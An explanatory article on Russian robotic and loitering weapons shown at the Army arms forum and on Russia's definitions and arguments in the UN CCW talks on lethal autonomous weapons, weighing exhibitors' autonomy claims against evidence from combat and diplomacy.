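# Russia's robotic weapons at the Army forum and its position in the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons

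## The Army forum, the Geneva talks and degrees of autonomy in weapons

The International Military-Technical Forum "Army" was an arms fair that Russia's Ministry of Defence held near Moscow every year from 2015 to 2024. Russian manufacturers showed robotic weapons there, and some told visitors that their machines could find targets and make decisions autonomously. Diplomats at the United Nations in Geneva use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS) for weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, though states still dispute what the term covers. Since 2017, Russian diplomats have argued at the Geneva talks that no such weapons exist yet and that no new treaty on them is needed.

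Exhibitors' sales claims at the Army forum seem to contradict Russia's position in the Geneva talks. The extent of the contradiction depends on what an exhibitor meant by "autonomous" and whether he spoke for anyone besides his own firm.

### The forum, 2015 to 2024

The first forum ran from 16 to 19 June 2015 in a new exhibition centre at Patriot Park, a military-themed park at Kubinka, outside Moscow. The Defence Ministry had never organised an event of this scale with foreign partners, according to the state news agency TASS (2015), and exhibitors were to show about 5,000 items in some 50 thematic clusters, from clothing and medicine to aerospace technology.

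Officials talked about foreign sales more than the forum's other purposes. Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu called the complex a "military supermarket" where foreign armed forces could try out and buy equipment, International Business Times (2015) reported. Chinese, French, German and South Korean companies took part that year. The ministry had forecast guests from about 100 countries, but at the opening President Vladimir Putin counted delegates from 59, according to Interfax's *Demand for Russian weapons stable, orders formed for years ahead* (2015). The organisers' other figures also deserve some caution.

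The fair was also aimed at Russians. Pavel Zolotaryov, deputy director of the official Institute of USA-Canada Studies in Moscow, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian microwave cannon added to arms catalog* (2015) that one major purpose was "to stimulate patriotic feeling" and to improve the military's image, especially among the young. The programme included aerobatics, a "tank ballet" and a new generation of fighting robots, so from the fair's first year robotic weapons were among the attractions meant to impress.

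The ministry also bought weapons at the forum, and these purchases could be worth more than exports. Fediushko and Novichkov (2021) reported in *Army 2021*, for the defence publisher Janes, that during the 2021 forum the ministry signed 41 contracts worth 500 billion roubles (about $6.8 billion) with 27 Russian defence enterprises, while the state arms exporter Rosoboronexport signed foreign deals worth about $2.4 billion. The ministry's list of purchases included several types of drone. Contracts of that size take longer than a week to negotiate, so the parties probably used the forum more to sign and announce them than to choose weapons.

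Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed the event. The tenth edition ran for three days, from 12 to 14 August 2024, instead of the usual week. Its stated main goal was to bring designers and developers together to meet the needs of the "special military operation", the official Russian name for the war. According to the organisers' website, International Military-Technical Forum ARMY, 1,069 enterprises and organisations showed 21,322 products, 434 of them foreign. The states with national displays or company stands were Belarus, China, India and Iran. A separate area held more than 250 exhibits from what the organisers called the "people's military-industrial complex", the regions, civilian firms and volunteers that send supplies to the front. The ministry signed contracts for 500 billion roubles, the same round total as three years earlier. The forum's list of topics had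 separate headings for unmanned aircraft and robotic systems.

That was the last edition. The organisers had scheduled Army-2025 for 11 to 14 August 2025, but in July the event disappeared from the park's calendar without explanation, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Quietly Cancels Flagship Arms Expo* (2025), which cited two Russian dailies. The organising company then described the forum as "rescheduled for a later date", TASS's *Russia’s Army-2025 event rescheduled for a later time* (2025) reported, but no later date followed. The government's exhibition list for 2026 and 2027, which Interfax summarised in *Govt approves list of int'l defense exhibitions in Russia for 2026-2027* (2025), included an Army forum in 2027 but none in 2026. It also included a different show at Kubinka, for products of leading defence enterprises. On 12 November 2026 the government removed Army-2027 too,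 according to The Moscow Times' *Власти третий год подряд не будут проводить ключевую выставку российских вооружений* (2026).

No Army forum took place in 2025 or 2026, so everything exhibitors claimed at earlier forums is at least two years old. Those claims do not reflect what Russian engineers have learned about drones at the front since August 2024.

### The Convention and the consensus rule

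The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The main text is a framework, and the rules on particular weapons are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A state that joins must accept at least two of them. Rules on LAWS could therefore be added as a sixth protocol, and fourteen states submitted a draft of one in 2023.

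*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Convention has 128 member states. They include Russia, the United States, China, India, Israel and Ukraine. Their membership is the best argument for holding the talks under the Convention, since rules agreed without the states most able to build such weapons would do little to restrain them.

The drawback is the consensus rule, under which CCW meetings adopt a decision only if no member state objects. The 128 governments do not all have to vote yes, but a single objection can block a mandate, a report or even an agenda. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records that in November 2017 the chair of the annual meeting proposed a revised agenda but found no consensus for it, so the delegates had to fall back on the version from August.

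States that lose patience with the Geneva talks can turn to the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus and adopted its third resolution on LAWS in December 2025. They could also write a treaty outside the UN, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) describe both routes in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, and found that most states still preferred the CCW for now.

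Within the CCW, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) open to every member state does this work. A review conference set it up in December 2016, and it began work in 2017. In 2018 the group drew up ten possible guiding principles. It agreed on eleven in 2019, after an addition on human-machine interaction, but they are not legally binding. In November 2023 the member states gave the group a three-year mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase left open whether the instrument would be a binding treaty or a political declaration, and without it there would probably have been no mandate.

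From 2024 the group worked on a "rolling text", a draft of such elements that its chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The draft has sections on what counts as LAWS, how existing law applies, prohibitions and regulations, other measures to ensure compliance, and accountability. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* listed the group's last session under that mandate as scheduled for 31 August to 4 September 2026. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reported that the member states agreed in November 2026 to continue until 2028.

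### Degrees of autonomy

The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) notes that autonomy is a spectrum and that different functions of the same weapon can have different degrees of it. Asking whether a weapon "is autonomous" therefore rarely gets a useful answer. Four degrees of autonomy are enough to classify most of what exhibitors showed at the Army forum.

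| Degree | What the machine does | What the human does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Carries out commands | Drives, aims and fires | A soldier steers a small armed tracked vehicle by radio and video link |
| Automatic driving or tracking | Follows a route, or keeps a gun on a moving object | Chooses the target and fires | A gunner marks a truck on a screen, and the turret follows the truck until the gunner pulls the trigger |
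| Attack under supervision | Detects, selects and fires | Switches the system on, watches, and can stop it | A warship's defensive gun shoots at incoming missiles while an officer stands by to halt it |
| Attack with no human involvement | Searches, selects and attacks | Nothing after launch | A loitering munition, an expendable drone that circles an area and then dives on a target and explodes, hits any enemy radar it happens to find |

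The most important step in the Geneva talks is the one from automatic tracking to supervised attack, where the machine takes over what diplomats call the critical functions of selecting a target and attacking it. This step matters because international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in war, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military gain. These judgments are about whom and what to hit, and depend little on how the weapon reached the spot.

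A robot vehicle might cross thirty kilometres of forest without help and then wait for a soldier to choose a target and fire. The engineering is impressive, and its failures can be dangerous (the vehicle may run somebody over), but a person still makes the decision that IHL regulates. A gun turret fixed to a concrete post performs both critical functions alone if it fires at whatever its software classifies as an intruder. An exhibitor could truthfully advertise the vehicle as autonomous, and a visitor might easily think the turret was the more primitive machine.

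*Avtonomnost*, the ordinary Russian word for autonomy, is also the technical term for endurance, the time that a ship or vehicle can operate without fresh supplies. So a figure for "autonomy" in a Russian data sheet may mean hours of battery life.

Even the critical functions are not clearly defined. Bruun and colleagues report that the experts spent much of 2025 debating whether to list identifying possible targets as a separate function, alongside selecting and engaging one. India, Japan and Singapore wanted all three in the description of LAWS, partly because looser wording might cover guided missiles. Most other states, including Switzerland and the United Kingdom, replied that selecting already includes identifying, and that the extra word could make the description too narrow. The distinction matters because software that recognises a tank and draws a box around it on the operator's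 screen has identified a target but not selected one, and much of what manufacturers call artificial intelligence may be of this kind.

The quality of supervision also depends on the time available. An officer with a minute to look at the screen can exercise judgment, but one with three seconds can do little except trust the machine. Many states therefore want a treaty to require "meaningful human control", and in 2025 support grew in the GGE for a softer wording, "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Bruun and colleagues found that states disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross held that IHL already implies such control, while the United States regarded it as useful guidance for obeying the law but not as a legal requirement in itself.

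Inspecting an exhibited vehicle does not reveal whether it can select its own targets. The same vehicle, with the same gun and cameras, can run by remote control in one mode and select its own targets in another, depending on its software and the orders that troops receive. Demonstrations and brochures do not settle the question either, because a vehicle whose gun is fired by an operator may also have an autonomous mode, and an advertised autonomous mode may not work.

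Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For a remote-controlled robot, reviewers can focus on the gun and its ammunition, because a soldier distinguishes combatants from civilians. For a weapon that selects its own targets, they must also establish how reliably the software makes that distinction, and in what surroundings. A few days on a test range will not settle this. The state carries out the review itself and has no duty to publish the result. In the GGE's 2018 debate, some delegations wanted better reviews and more exchange of practice. Others wanted a binding treaty as well, and some held that IHL already applied in full and needed no addition.

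### Three Russian voices

Russians in at least three different roles have talked about robotic weapons, so "Russia says" is a poor way to introduce a statement on the subject.

Manufacturers make claims at arms fairs to sell their products. Many of them belong to the state through Rostec, the corporation that also owns Rosoboronexport, but their claims do not commit the government to anything, least of all to a legal definition. When a manufacturer calls a weapon "autonomous", the word is advertising until a test or a sale shows what it means.

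The Ministry of Defence hosted the forum and was the manufacturers' largest customer. Its officials had reasons to praise the products on show, including those the ministry had not bought. The ministry's contracts are better evidence than its speeches, but a contract for a drone shows only that the ministry wanted it, not whether a person or the drone would choose the targets.

The Foreign Ministry represents Russia in Geneva, and its delegates' statements on the record are the official Russian position. The delegates do not design or buy weapons. When they say that LAWS do not exist, they are using the definition they want a treaty discussion to adopt, which may be far narrower than an engineer's. Some Russians who speak in Geneva are not diplomats. In April 2018, Viacheslav Pshikhopov, a professor at Russia's Southern Federal University, spoke to the GGE on a panel about military applications.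 An expert's talk of this kind is not a government statement.

President Putin, who has authority over both ministries, opened the 2022 forum by naming robotics among new Russian weapons, many of which he said were "years, and maybe even decades" ahead of foreign ones, TASS (2022) reported. He was comparing technical and tactical performance in front of prospective buyers, and his claim is consistent with a human making every decision to fire.

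If a company's brochure conflicts with a diplomat's speech, the company may only have exaggerated. The Russian government would be contradicting itself if the Defence Ministry announced that it had fielded a weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own, while the Foreign Ministry denied that such weapons exist. Establishing that would take much stronger evidence than a brochure.

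## What exhibitors claimed for robotic weapons at the Army forum

Much of what exhibitors said about autonomy at the Army forum was too vague to test. The rifle maker Kalashnikov, part of Rostec, came closest to advertising a gun that chooses its own targets and fires, but the evidence comes from the company itself. Kalashnikov exaggerated when it said in 2019 that its Lancet drone could find targets autonomously. In Syria, the Uran-9 robot tank fell far short of its advertised control range. A robot dog with a rocket launcher was almost certainly a Chinese consumer product. The best-supported statement came from a Defence Ministry colonel, who said in 2024 that jamming was pushing developers to make remotely controlled machines autonomous.

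### Kalashnikov's combat module, 2017 and 2018

A combat module is a gun on a powered mount, with sights and a computer, that troops can fix to a vehicle or a post. In July 2017 Kalashnikov's director for communications, Sofiya Ivanova, told TASS that the company had developed a "fully automated" module. According to TASS's *Kalashnikov gunmaker develops combat module based on artificial intelligence* (2017), neural networks, a kind of software that learns from examples, enabled it to "identify targets and make decisions".

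That phrase is TASS's summary. In the sentences the agency quoted, Ivanova promised a range of products based on neural networks and a demonstration of the module at Army-2017, but she did not mention decisions. The "decision" in the summary might mean classifying an object as a truck, turning the gun towards it, or firing.

Foreign coverage soon focused on shooting. Defense One's *Russian Weapons Maker To Build AI-Directed Guns* reported that Ivanova had described a module that could "identify and shoot at its targets", although the TASS story does not mention shooting. Kalashnikov did not answer Defense One's request for comment before publication. The technology site New Atlas noted that Ivanova's comments were brief, but still reported that Russia was about to demonstrate "actual autonomous combat robots".

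Shortly before the forum, Kalashnikov's director general, Alexei Krivoruchko, said that the technology was in successful use but that "we cannot demonstrate openly everything", according to DefenseMirror's *Kalashnikov To Begin Production Of Combat Module Using Neural Network Technologies* (2017). He hoped to begin serial production the next year.

At Army-2017 the company showed a gun turret. Its deputy head for marketing and sales, Vladimir Dmitriev, said that once the neural network had recognised a potential target it could "make a decision on how to act". The company's presentation described the turret as working either by remote control or "independently". The American gun blog The Truth About Guns concluded that the system could identify and shoot targets without any human intervention. That is a natural reading, but Dmitriev is not quoted as saying so.

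The claim became explicit a year later at Army-2018, where Kalashnikov mounted an automatic weapon station on the Soratnik, its tracked robot vehicle. The defence news site Army Recognition published a description of the station's two modes. In one, an operator controls the gun remotely while software recognises and tracks targets. In the other, "combat artificial intelligence" detects and recognises targets, ranks them, directs the tracking and "makes a decision about opening fire". The same sentences accompany a video on Military.com, *AI Machine Gun Destroys Targets on its Own*, so both sites probably reprinted a company text.

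In the mode shown in the video, the station scans a sector, labels each threatening object as a person or a machine, calculates how many shots it needs and fires them. It can also exclude harmless objects such as animals. It was suggested for guarding perimeters, and the selling point was that it would not get tired or inattentive as human guards do.

The record does not show Kalashnikov saying in 2017 that the module fires without permission, but the 2018 description comes very close to that claim. Once someone switches on the second mode, software is supposed to handle everything from detection to firing. The description does not specify whether a guard must approve each engagement or can interrupt one.

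There is also no way to check how well the station works, because a company video gives no error rate. Telling a person from a cow is also much easier than telling a soldier from a farmer. Russian military authors claimed less for robots of this class. *Russian Robotics* (Thomas, 2021), a study for the American research organisation MITRE, cites a 2019 article by P. A. Dulnev and V. V. Korablin on robotic strike systems, including the Soratnik. They wrote that only a human using remote control was trusted at the time with the decision to open fire. *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (Nadibaidze, 2022) reports that in January 2022 the Soratnik was still in development and had only "the potential for an autonomous mode".

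### The Uran-9 in Syria

The Uran-9 appeared at the forum earlier than Kalashnikov's turret. A photograph in Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran 9 tank robot in Syria* (2018) shows it at Army-2016. It is a 12-tonne tracked vehicle with a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles, and its crew was supposed to be able to control it from 1.8 miles (2.9 km) away, according to the American military site Task & Purpose.

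The Ukrainian state outlet UNITED24 Media says the vehicle can be operated remotely, can perform limited autonomous functions if the signal fails, and has "some limited ability" to detect, identify and engage enemy forces without manual direction. Nadibaidze also says it has remote and autonomous modes, but notes that the unmanned vehicles Russia actually used were still remotely operated.

The Russian military sent the Uran-9 to Syria, and in April 2018 A. P. Anisimov, a senior researcher at one of the Defence Ministry's own institutes, presented the results at a conference in St Petersburg. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* summarises his findings:

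- Among low-rise buildings, the average range of reliable control was 300 to 500 metres.
- The crew lost control for up to a minute on 17 occasions, and for up to an hour and a half on two more.
- The cannon fired late six times and failed completely once.
- The vehicle could fire only when stationary, because its weapons and sights had no stabilisation.
- Its optics could identify targets no more than 2 km away and often produced false signals.

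Anisimov concluded that modern Russian combat ground robots, not just this one, could not yet carry out their tasks in conventional combat. He was criticising his own ministry's equipment before a Russian audience, which makes him more credible than any exhibitor. An English version of his findings by the armour blog btvtinfo (2019) also indicates that people were aiming the weapons, because it includes a complaint that the firing operators' screens were monochrome and low-resolution.

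The exhibited vehicle was real, but it did not achieve its claimed control range when used among buildings. The army adopted it anyway, and it took part in the Zapad-2021 exercise while developers were still trying to correct the faults.

An armed vehicle that loses contact for ninety minutes needs either a better radio link or the ability to operate without one. Allik and colleagues argued in *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (2021), before the full-scale war in Ukraine, that the need for secure communications between robots and command posts would lead the Russian military to see greater autonomy as a possible solution. They also found that Russian military thinkers expected the "trigger" to stay with a human operator, but they could not tell whether pulling it meant approving each shot or authorising a robot to complete a whole mission on its own.

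Driving without a radio link is easier than targeting without one. In 2021 the Marker, a ground robot from Russia's Advanced Research Foundation, patrolled the Vostochny cosmodrome in what its developers called a fully autonomous mode, using cameras and other sensors to avoid obstacles. Nadibaidze describes this trial, which took place away from the forum and concerned navigation, not targeting.

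### The Lancet and the Kub

At Army-2019, Kalashnikov presented the Lancet, a loitering munition made by its subsidiary ZALA Aero. In its announcement, published by Russian Aviation as *Kalashnikov presented precision UAV weapon system ZALA LANCET* (2019), the company called the weapon "capable of autonomously finding and hitting a target" and said its testing was complete. Taken literally, the quoted phrase covers both selecting and attacking a target.

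Dmitriev, by then Kalashnikov's director general, made a different claim at the same show. He said the Lancet had a television guidance unit that let an operator control it even in the last stage of flight, Army Recognition reported. Both statements could be true, since the announcement listed guidance by coordinates, by camera and by a combination of the two. A drone that flies to coordinates entered before launch reaches its target autonomously in a loose sense, but a person has found the target for it.

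Unlike the turret, the Lancet has a long combat record. In *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, Spencer Faragasso of the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, studied images of downed and dismantled drones. Faragasso describes a crew of two who launch the munition from a catapult and a ground operator who controls it. One drone contained a Jetson TX2, a compact Nvidia computer suited to recognising objects in video. Faragasso writes that the Lancet "reportedly" could identify and attack targets autonomously. The computer shows that the drone could run recognition software, but not what the software did or whether the operator still made the final decision to attack.

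Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone* describes a video of a Lancet attack on a rocket launcher near Toretsk. The operator first holds the launcher inside a large square. A green border then appears with the message "target acquired", and the crosshair stays on the launcher until impact. The drone tracks the target automatically, but only after a person has chosen it. SOFX's *Russia’s Lancet Drone May Have Autonomous Targeting Capabilities* (2024) reports that by March 2024 the display had begun to show the names of vehicle types instead of a generic lock message. The new labels suggest that the software was also identifying objects, which is still less than selecting one to attack.

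Even this much was in doubt. DroneXL's *The Promising Yet Flawed Journey of the Lancet Drone* (2024) reported signs of serious trouble with the automatic mode. ZALA's head, Alexander Zakharov, said on television in July 2023 that the drone worked through "specific algorithms" and not artificial intelligence, if the Spanish-language site Israel Noticias quoted him accurately. His statement suggests that the drone lacked AI, since a manufacturer would be unlikely to play down a fashionable feature that its product had.

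Ukrainian military intelligence gave the clearest account in March 2026. Euromaidan Press' *GUR* reported its statement that pilots still had to steer the Lancet in real time, while the Russians were "trying to introduce elements of autonomous guidance". Ukraine has little reason to understate Russian autonomous weapons, so this is strong evidence that Kalashnikov exaggerated nearly seven years earlier when it advertised a drone that finds its own targets.

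ZALA unveiled the Lancet-E, an export version of its Lancet loitering munition, at Army-2024, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Zala Aero unveils new Lancet-E loitering munition system*. At an arms fair in Abu Dhabi in early 2025, it showed an improved model with "automatic search and identification of priority targets", according to Novichkov's *IDEX 2025*. ZALA also published a tally of 3,000 targets hit between July 2022 and February 2025, including 353 tanks. Even if the tally is right, it is evidence only that the weapon is effective and doesn't indicate who picked the targets. The improved model also had a jam-proof communication channel, so its designers evidently still expected it to need a link to an operator.

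At Army-2021, ZALA showed a naval version of the Kub, its earlier loitering munition, but only as a full-scale mock-up, Novichkov reported for Janes. The display therefore cannot support any claim about the weapon's targeting.

### The robot dog of 2022

The little-known company Machine Intellect claimed the least autonomy for its exhibit, which attracted the most ridicule. At Army-2022 it showed the M-81, a four-legged robot in a black cloth cover with an RPG-26 anti-tank rocket launcher on its back. A company spokesperson told the state news agency RIA Novosti that the robot could carry and fire weapons, designate targets, patrol and stand guard, and that in civilian use it could deliver medicine and cross rubble, The Moscow Times (2022) reported. The company did not say whether a person would pull the trigger, and in RIA Novosti's video the robot only walked, lay down and spun around.

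Journalists quickly noticed that the M-81's body shape and camera positions matched those of the Go1, a $2,700 companion robot sold by the Chinese firm Unitree. The American defence site The War Zone, in *Russia's Rocket-Toting Robot Dog Is Chinese, For Sale On Alibaba*, and the Russian investigative outlet The Insider both made the identification. The developers did not comment on the resemblance to the Go1, but said that the M-81 looked like a dog because of "bionics".

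The identification rests on appearance because nobody took the cover off, but other details are consistent with it. The Insider's *Chinese home bot passed off as combat robodog at Russia's Army 2022* reported that the company had registered only in April 2022, four months before the show, at an ordinary apartment building in St Petersburg. The Go1 can carry about 3 kg. The Insider put the loaded launcher's weight at 4.7 kg, which would be too much, but The Moscow Times put it at no more than 3 kg, just within the limit. The Go1's Russian importer advised walking it only in sunny weather. American bloggers who had mounted guns on a Go1 found that the recoil could knock it over, though they did not try a rocket launcher.

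If the identification is right, the claims about combat were badly exaggerated and the forum's organisers demanded little of exhibitors. They let a company a few months old show a disguised toy as a weapon at the Defence Ministry's fair, and a state news agency publicised it.

### Jamming and the 2024 forum

By August 2024, exhibitors could draw on more than two years of war in Ukraine. Colonel Vasiliy Yelistratov, head of the Defence Ministry's directorate for developing artificial intelligence, told reporters at Army-2024 that troops had tested the robotic systems at every stand, "without exception", in the war zone, and that developers had modified them in response. His claim is hard to believe because it is so broad, and outsiders cannot check it.

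He then said that, because of electronic warfare, remotely controlled systems were not effective enough and developers were using artificial intelligence "to make these systems autonomous", according to the Russian Defence Ministry's *ARMY 2024 Forum shows robotics adapted to real combat conditions* (2024).

An ordinary attack drone sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands by radio. A jammer drowns out one or both signals, and its effect grows as the drone approaches whatever the jammer is protecting. The pilot therefore tends to lose the picture in the last few hundred metres, when he needs it most. Hills and buildings can cut the link too. If the drone has stored an image of the target and can steer towards it without further commands, losing the signal near the target matters much less.

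Both armies came to this solution. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) dates their growing interest in it to at least mid-2023 and describes Ukraine's work as a response to Russian jamming. Yelistratov's account of the motive is therefore well supported and agrees with what Allik and colleagues expected in 2021.

He did not say which functions developers were automating. According to the Molfar Intelligence Institute and the Ukrainian outlet AIN (2026), jamming justifies automatic homing on a target that an operator has already chosen, and a cheap computer the size of a credit card is enough for that. More expensive modules such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin can also detect and classify possible targets. Molfar and AIN argue that existing hardware and software could work without the operator's confirmation. Removing that step would let Russia hit moving targets far behind the front, where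 it has no reliable link to its drones. They add that large numbers of cheap weapons would make up for an error rate of 25%. That may be true for whoever launches them, but the errors would harm people near the wrong targets.

Russia appears to have taken this step, at least experimentally. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian specialists found a camera and a Jetson Orin computer in the wreckage but no antenna for contact with an operator. The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The specialists also found terrain images for navigation in the computer's unencrypted memory, along with code that indicated which kinds of object the software had been trained to attack.

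They believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where the software would pick the exact point to attack, such as a propane tank. Instead, the drone failed to steer around a nearby building and exploded beside it, The Insider reported. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but resellers do.

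This account relies heavily on Ukrainian officials, who are a party to the war. The New York Times reporters saw and photographed the computers in two similar drones, but not the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Meduza notes that before that attack, both sides had used machine vision on a large scale only to lock onto targets that operators had already chosen. Ukraine, too, is testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets.

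## Russia's position in the Geneva talks, 2017 to 2026

Russia has opposed binding rules on LAWS throughout the Geneva talks. Its diplomats define these weapons so narrowly that few or none exist, and they argue that existing law would cover any that did. In November 2026 they used the consensus rule to keep the word "negotiate" out of the mandate for the next two years. Part of Russia's position has changed since 2017 and 2018, when it cited the absence of working LAWS as a reason for caution. Its main papers since then omit that point and make stronger claims for the weapons' advantages.

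### How Russia defines LAWS

Russia cited a lack of "working samples" of LAWS in a paper for the GGE's first session, in November 2017. Reaching Critical Will, a peace organisation's disarmament programme, includes the paper among the session's working papers in its archive *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

In April 2018, Russia complained in *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* of "speculative discussions divorced from reality", which it blamed on the lack of "actually operating LAWS" and of an agreed definition. It noted that some states counted semi-autonomous and automated weapons as LAWS and so believed that LAWS were already in wide use. Russia thought that real LAWS, with "advanced" artificial intelligence, lay in the future, and it wanted the GGE to discuss only what they might one day be.

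As an example, the diplomats quoted a definition that the Defence Ministry used. It described an autonomous weapons system as "an unmanned piece of technical equipment that is not a munition" and that performs military and support tasks autonomously, under an operator's remote control, or by a mix of the two. In the English version, at least, a robot that a soldier drives and fires by radio would qualify, so the definition seems to cover military robots in general. Such robots existed in 2018, and Russia had already sent one model, the Uran-9, to Syria. A further note exempted mines, unguided munitions and munitions under an operator's control. This exemption would be unnecessary if the definition already excluded all munitions.

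Russia objected to defining LAWS only by their critical functions, identifying a target and ordering a hit, because then "we would have to include the already available highly automated war systems". Russia was thus acknowledging that weapons already in service could perform these functions, so its claim that LAWS did not exist depended mostly on how it defined the term.

In March 2019 Russia proposed a definition for the talks. The Russian Federation's *Potential opportunities and limitations of military uses of lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2019) limited the subject to fully autonomous systems, meaning "unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carry out combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator". The definition no longer mentioned remote control, but it still exempted munitions. The Russian for "other than ordnance" is *ne yavlyayushchiesya boepripasami*,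 literally "that are not munitions", and *boepripas* is also the noun in the usual Russian term for a loitering munition.

Russia also opposed any discussion of drones under this heading, calling them "a particular case of highly automated systems". This position excludes drones by vehicle type, regardless of what their software can do. A drone that found and attacked targets without an operator would otherwise seem to fit the definition.

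Russia has kept its core wording. Its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General repeated the phrases about ordnance and the operator, and added an objection to defining LAWS "through functions only". The submission did not mention drones.

This definition is hard to reconcile with Russia's conditions for using LAWS. In 2019 and 2024, Russia wrote that an operator or a higher-level control system should be able to intervene and switch such a weapon off, partly or completely. If being able to intervene counts as involvement, the definition excludes any weapon that lets an operator do so. Otherwise, it covers more weapons than its wording suggests.

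The GGE on LAWS's draft, *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, took the approach that Russia had advised against. It describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The draft does not exempt munitions or drones, though it leaves room to exclude certain types of system later. A weapon still counts as a LAWS if a person sets the parameters of its targets, plans its route, launches it and watches it fly, as long as it can identify, select and engage a target alone. Russia's phrase "any involvement" would exclude many such weapons.

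### The case against binding rules

Russia mainly argues that IHL already applies to LAWS in full and needs no adaptation. It opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium on that ground in its *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021). It argues that an indiscriminate attack is illegal whatever weapon carries it out, and that the official who orders the use of a LAWS remains responsible for it. Russia also says it reviews its own new weapons as Article 36 requires. But it rejects any mandatory common procedure for these reviews, and because the results can stay secret, other governments cannot check that it complies.

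Hardly anyone in Geneva disputes that IHL applies. The objection is that its general rules leave too much open when a machine selects the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gave an example in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A civilian bus carrying soldiers can be a lawful target, but it regains its protection once it returns to purely civilian use, and an autonomous weapon might still strike it then. The ICRC therefore wanted to restrict the targets of LAWS to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars.

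It also wanted a ban on LAWS that target people. It had difficulty imagining realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. Both proposals would add to existing IHL, so they test Russia's argument better than restating the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants would. Some delegations objected in March 2026 that concepts such as human control do not appear in the text of existing IHL. According to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, Pakistan replied that what mattered was whether the safeguards could meet the challenges of this century. Varella was writing for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which supports a treaty.

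Russia also holds that regulation is premature. It wants states to agree on terms first, and it expects attitudes to the technology to change with experience. This was a reasonable case for waiting in 2018, but it became partly circular as the talks went on, because Russia demanded a common definition before any discussion of rules while resisting the functional definition that the GGE was drafting. In a 2026 paper on military AI, Russia extended the argument to a more basic term. It said that states had yet to harmonise even the definition of "AI", and that it was too early to discuss restrictions until they had a common language.

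Austria answered in September 2026 that technical progress left no more time, and that another mandate only to discuss the outstanding issues would not settle them. Its statement is in the automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The CCW's members set a precedent for acting early in 1995, when they banned blinding lasers before such weapons were in general use.

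Russia has also argued that machines make fewer mistakes than people. In its 2019 paper, it suggested that LAWS could destroy military facilities, guard nuclear power plants and dams, eliminate terrorist groups and protect civilians. It also suggested that they would reduce the harm caused by an operator's errors, mental and physical state, and "ethical, religious or moral stance". Tired or frightened soldiers do shoot the wrong people, but it is odd to count morals as a source of error, because they may also stop a soldier from firing on somebody who is surrendering.

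Russia also gave little evidence. Its example in 2018 was the difference between guided and unguided bombs. Guided bombs are more accurate, but guidance steers a weapon to a target that a person may still have chosen. None of Russia's papers from 2018 to 2026 gives an error rate for a machine that selects its own targets.

Russia's position is also awkward because it lists the benefits of weapons that supposedly do not exist. Russia can avoid a flat contradiction, because in 2018 it was largely praising existing automated systems, and in 2019 it wrote of what "potential LAWS" could do. A government may reasonably predict that a future weapon will be accurate. It is harder to argue both that LAWS are too poorly understood to regulate and that they are understood well enough to say they would spare civilians. Russia's predictions have also become closer to statements of fact. By 2024 it was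 calling it "common knowledge" that LAWS could outperform a human operator, and in September 2026 its delegate saw big advantages "already at this stage".

Russia's position on human control is closer to that of other states than its rejection of the term "meaningful human control" suggests. It accepts that people must keep control of LAWS, but argues that the word "meaningful" has no basis in law and politicises the talks. It wants each state to choose its own methods, which need not include direct control. The methods it listed in 2024 include limits on target types, duration and area of operation, as well as timely deactivation, realistic testing and trained operators. The rolling text of December 2025 contains much the same measures.

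The dispute is over whether other states could hold Russia to any of its listed methods of maintaining human control. The list also includes control over manufacture and disposal, so a government could claim to exercise human control without limiting any attack. In September, Austria objected that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" would undermine international humanitarian law. Russia is also inconsistent about its methods. In the 2026 paper, it named greater reliability as a way to maintain human control, but it also dismissed "reliability, explainability and traceability" as subjective concepts with no legal character.

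The United States objected more strongly to the term "human control". In March 2026 it refused to accept the term and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, Varella reported. Many delegations thought this wording was too weak to protect civilians.

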